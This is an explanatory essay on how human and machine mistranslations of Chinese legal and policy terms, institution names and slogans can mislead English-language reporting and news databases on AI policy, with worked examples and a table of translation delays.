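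Mistranslating a verb can change a rule's legal force. Chinese laws express duties with 应当, which legal translators render as "shall" but many dictionaries give as "should". Given the invented rule 提供者应当进行安全评估, one translator might write "Providers shall conduct a safety assessment" and another "Providers should conduct a security assessment". The second version turns a duty into advice and describes a different kind of assessment.

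French laws often state duties in the plain present tense, so "les fournisseurs veillent à", literally "providers ensure", means "providers shall ensure". Japanese laws often require people only to endeavour to do something (努めなければならない). If a translation drops "endeavour to", it turns a soft duty into a strict one. No one seems to have counted such errors in translated AI laws.

### Similar names for institutions, companies and models

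China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The body's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". An AI translator that doesn't know the official English name could translate the Chinese literally and make one organisation look like two.

China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, is easy to confuse with its Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A research institute of the police ministry helped to draft the technical document on generative AI. If a translator wrote only "the security ministry", readers might think the intelligence agency had helped.

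Specialists can make this kind of mistake too. In a note to its translation of that document, CSET gives an apparent former name of the standards committee as the "National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee". The Chinese characters printed beside it mean "information security", not "information technology", and CSET's translation of the 2023 draft has the right words. China has a separate committee for information technology standards, so the note names a different real body. This is a silent error, but anyone who reads Chinese can spot it from the characters.

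Company names are confusing for other reasons. In CSET's translation, Zhipu AI's legal name is Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology. Another company that helped with the document changed its Chinese name to one that literally means "half a universe" and its English name to Hangzhou kOS Technology.

DeepSeek is the name of a company, its chatbot and its models. In July 2025 a Chinese headline said that DeepSeek had apologised to the actor Wang Yibo. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025), an AI system had written the apology and the media had mistaken it for a real one. The Chinese headline is itself ambiguous, so even a perfect translation would suggest that the company had apologised.

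### Few documented cases

There seems to be no documented case of an AI translator's mistake changing a news report about AI policy. The closest example is a member's 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum, titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The English sentence it quoted used the term "general artificial intelligence", so the stronger claim was in the title, not the translation. Another member pointed out that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" might be a better translation and warned against relying on machine translation alone. The author replied, "Certainly changes things," but later argued that the sentence still mattered because a five-year plan commits more state resources than earlier policy documents.

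The better-known cases involve human translators. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of becoming 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Chinese has no word for "the" or "a", and 主要 can mean "main" or "major". MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) translates this as the "world's primary AI innovation center", which implies first place. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) has "a major center", which could be one of several. Caixin's headline overstates its own article, which gives only research breakthroughs as the goal for 2025.

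MacroPolo reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States. The wording may have added to the alarm, but the plan also set a goal of reaching a world-leading level in AI by 2030, so either translation would probably have worried him.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used the term from the Five-Year Plan in a statement. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated it as AGI, "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". ChinaTalk's newsletter also used AGI in its headline, *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, later contrasted the term with specialised AI, which fits the translation "general-purpose" better than AGI.

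These cases show that readers can draw different conclusions from different translations of the same words. They don't show how often this happens or that AI translators cause it more often than human translators. The confusions over committees, ministries and legal duties are plausible risks, but there is no recorded incident of them in the press.

### How a wrong word spreads

A translation error in a news database can affect many studies, not just one article's readers. GDELT is a free database of world news that researchers use to count events and topics. The translation system it introduced in 2015 handles 65 languages and has to finish each batch within 15 minutes. The GDELT Project's *GDELT Translingual* explains that translation quality falls when more news arrives. It also warns of numerous errors, especially in languages such as Chinese.

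That system takes many of its names from Wikipedia, and for some languages it chooses among possible translations partly by how well they match the database's categories. In GDELT's example, the most faithful translation of a German sentence about air strikes would not match, so the software looks for a version that does. This helps detect events but makes the English a less reliable record of what the reporter wrote.

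Suppose a database holds 1,000 Chinese articles about 人工智能安全, and its translator writes "AI safety" in 300 and "AI security" in 700. A search for "AI safety" finds 300. If an updated translator splits the same articles evenly between the two terms, the search finds 500, an apparent rise of 67% even though the Chinese text hasn't changed. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the translator would favor the same terms in the added articles.

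Some researchers check the data they take from GDELT. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* describes a study of protests in six European countries over seven years. The team collected more data, ran large-scale translation and had people code the results before trusting the data. They concluded that the "free" database needs a lot of extra labour and money.

Newer systems have different weaknesses. The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, from about 2021, describes commercial software that mistranslated the names of some of China's largest companies and turned a Spanish sentence meaning "He didn't comment" into a claim that he had told everyone he would never take sides.

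GDELT has since used Google's Gemini to translate nearly 3 million television broadcasts. GDELT Project's *A Major Breakthrough In Translation Scalability* reports no missing text and "no measurable hallucination". In earlier tests, GDELT Project's *Translating Television News From Across The World* found invented content from one Gemini setting but none from the reasoning models. These results are encouraging, but a check for invented content would not catch a translator that chose "security" where "safety" was meant.

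AI translators' errors can also end up in the sources they learn from. Wikipedia editors restricted some paid contributors after AI translations of articles swapped sources or added unsupported sentences, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles*. A wrong name that enters Wikipedia this way could reach GDELT's name list, though nobody has recorded an instance.

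Policy analysts also rely on short chains of sources and translations. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), the link for China's "AI Plus" programme leads to a Google Translate copy of a regulator's page, so an English reader who checks the source gets another automatic translation. An analysis by AEI, an American think tank, relies on the newsletter writer Bill Bishop's translation of the official report on Xi's 2025 remarks. Bishop is an experienced reader of Chinese policy, but anyone who cites the analysis also depends on his choice of words.

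### What specialist translators do better

Specialist translators can explain choices that an AI translator makes without comment. CSET names its translators and editors, links to the Chinese source and adds notes on difficult terms. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the 2017 plan, the four translators took responsibility for any errors and gave an email address for corrections.

But specialists take time. CSET's dates show how long an English reader might wait:

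| Chinese document | Published | CSET's translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's remarks on AI | 26 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 2 days |
| Draft requirements for generative AI | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 28 days |
| Party proposal for the Five-Year Plan | 28 October 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 108 days |
| Guidelines for AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 456 days |

The first and third rows come from CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) and *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). Xinhua had already published the Party proposal in English as "Recommendations", so a reporter who searched for CSET's title might not realise that both are translations of the same document.

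China's official English translations aren't always neutral. In January 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used a Chinese proverb to warn the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to behave or face the consequences. China's English statement translated this as "I hope you will act accordingly", according to Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*. The same article describes a report in which the RAND Corporation, a think tank, accuses prominent American specialists of making Chinese phrases sound more aggressive. One had translated 先手棋, a board-game term for taking the initiative, as "offensive moves". Bell (2022) warns in *Translators and traitors* that the Chinese foreign ministry's translations vary in quality and may differ from the Chinese because they address different readers.

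### The case for automatic translation

The strongest argument for using AI translators on policy documents is that most of these texts would otherwise go unread abroad. The Five-Year Plan runs to about 140 pages, and a team of specialists can't translate every ministry notice, local regulation and company statement. GDELT built its system because most news monitoring relied on English-language sources. Translating those nearly 3 million broadcasts into English cost $74,600, or about 2.5 cents each, according to GDELT Project's *Reaching Nearly 3M Global TV News Broadcasts Totaling 6B Seconds*. No human team could do that for a similar price.

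A translation with errors may do less harm than no translation if it alerts a reporter to a new regulation that the reporter would otherwise miss. Relying only on specialists also creates bias, because they choose which documents to translate, and outsiders may mistake those few for all of Chinese policy.

Automatic translation can also make checking easier if the publisher keeps the original beside it. Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is a bilingual text produced with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent. Its first part is titled "Striving to Open a New Situation in Building Modernization with Chinese Characteristics". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from an EU-funded project, translates that title as "Striving to Open up New Horizons for Chinese Modernization".

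The second is closer to the official English for 中国式现代化, because "with Chinese characteristics" normally translates a different phrase, 中国特色, as in "socialism with Chinese characteristics". An English reader who searched the AI version for that older slogan would find a reference that isn't in the Chinese title. But the Chinese title is on the same page, so anyone who knows both phrases can quickly see the mistake.
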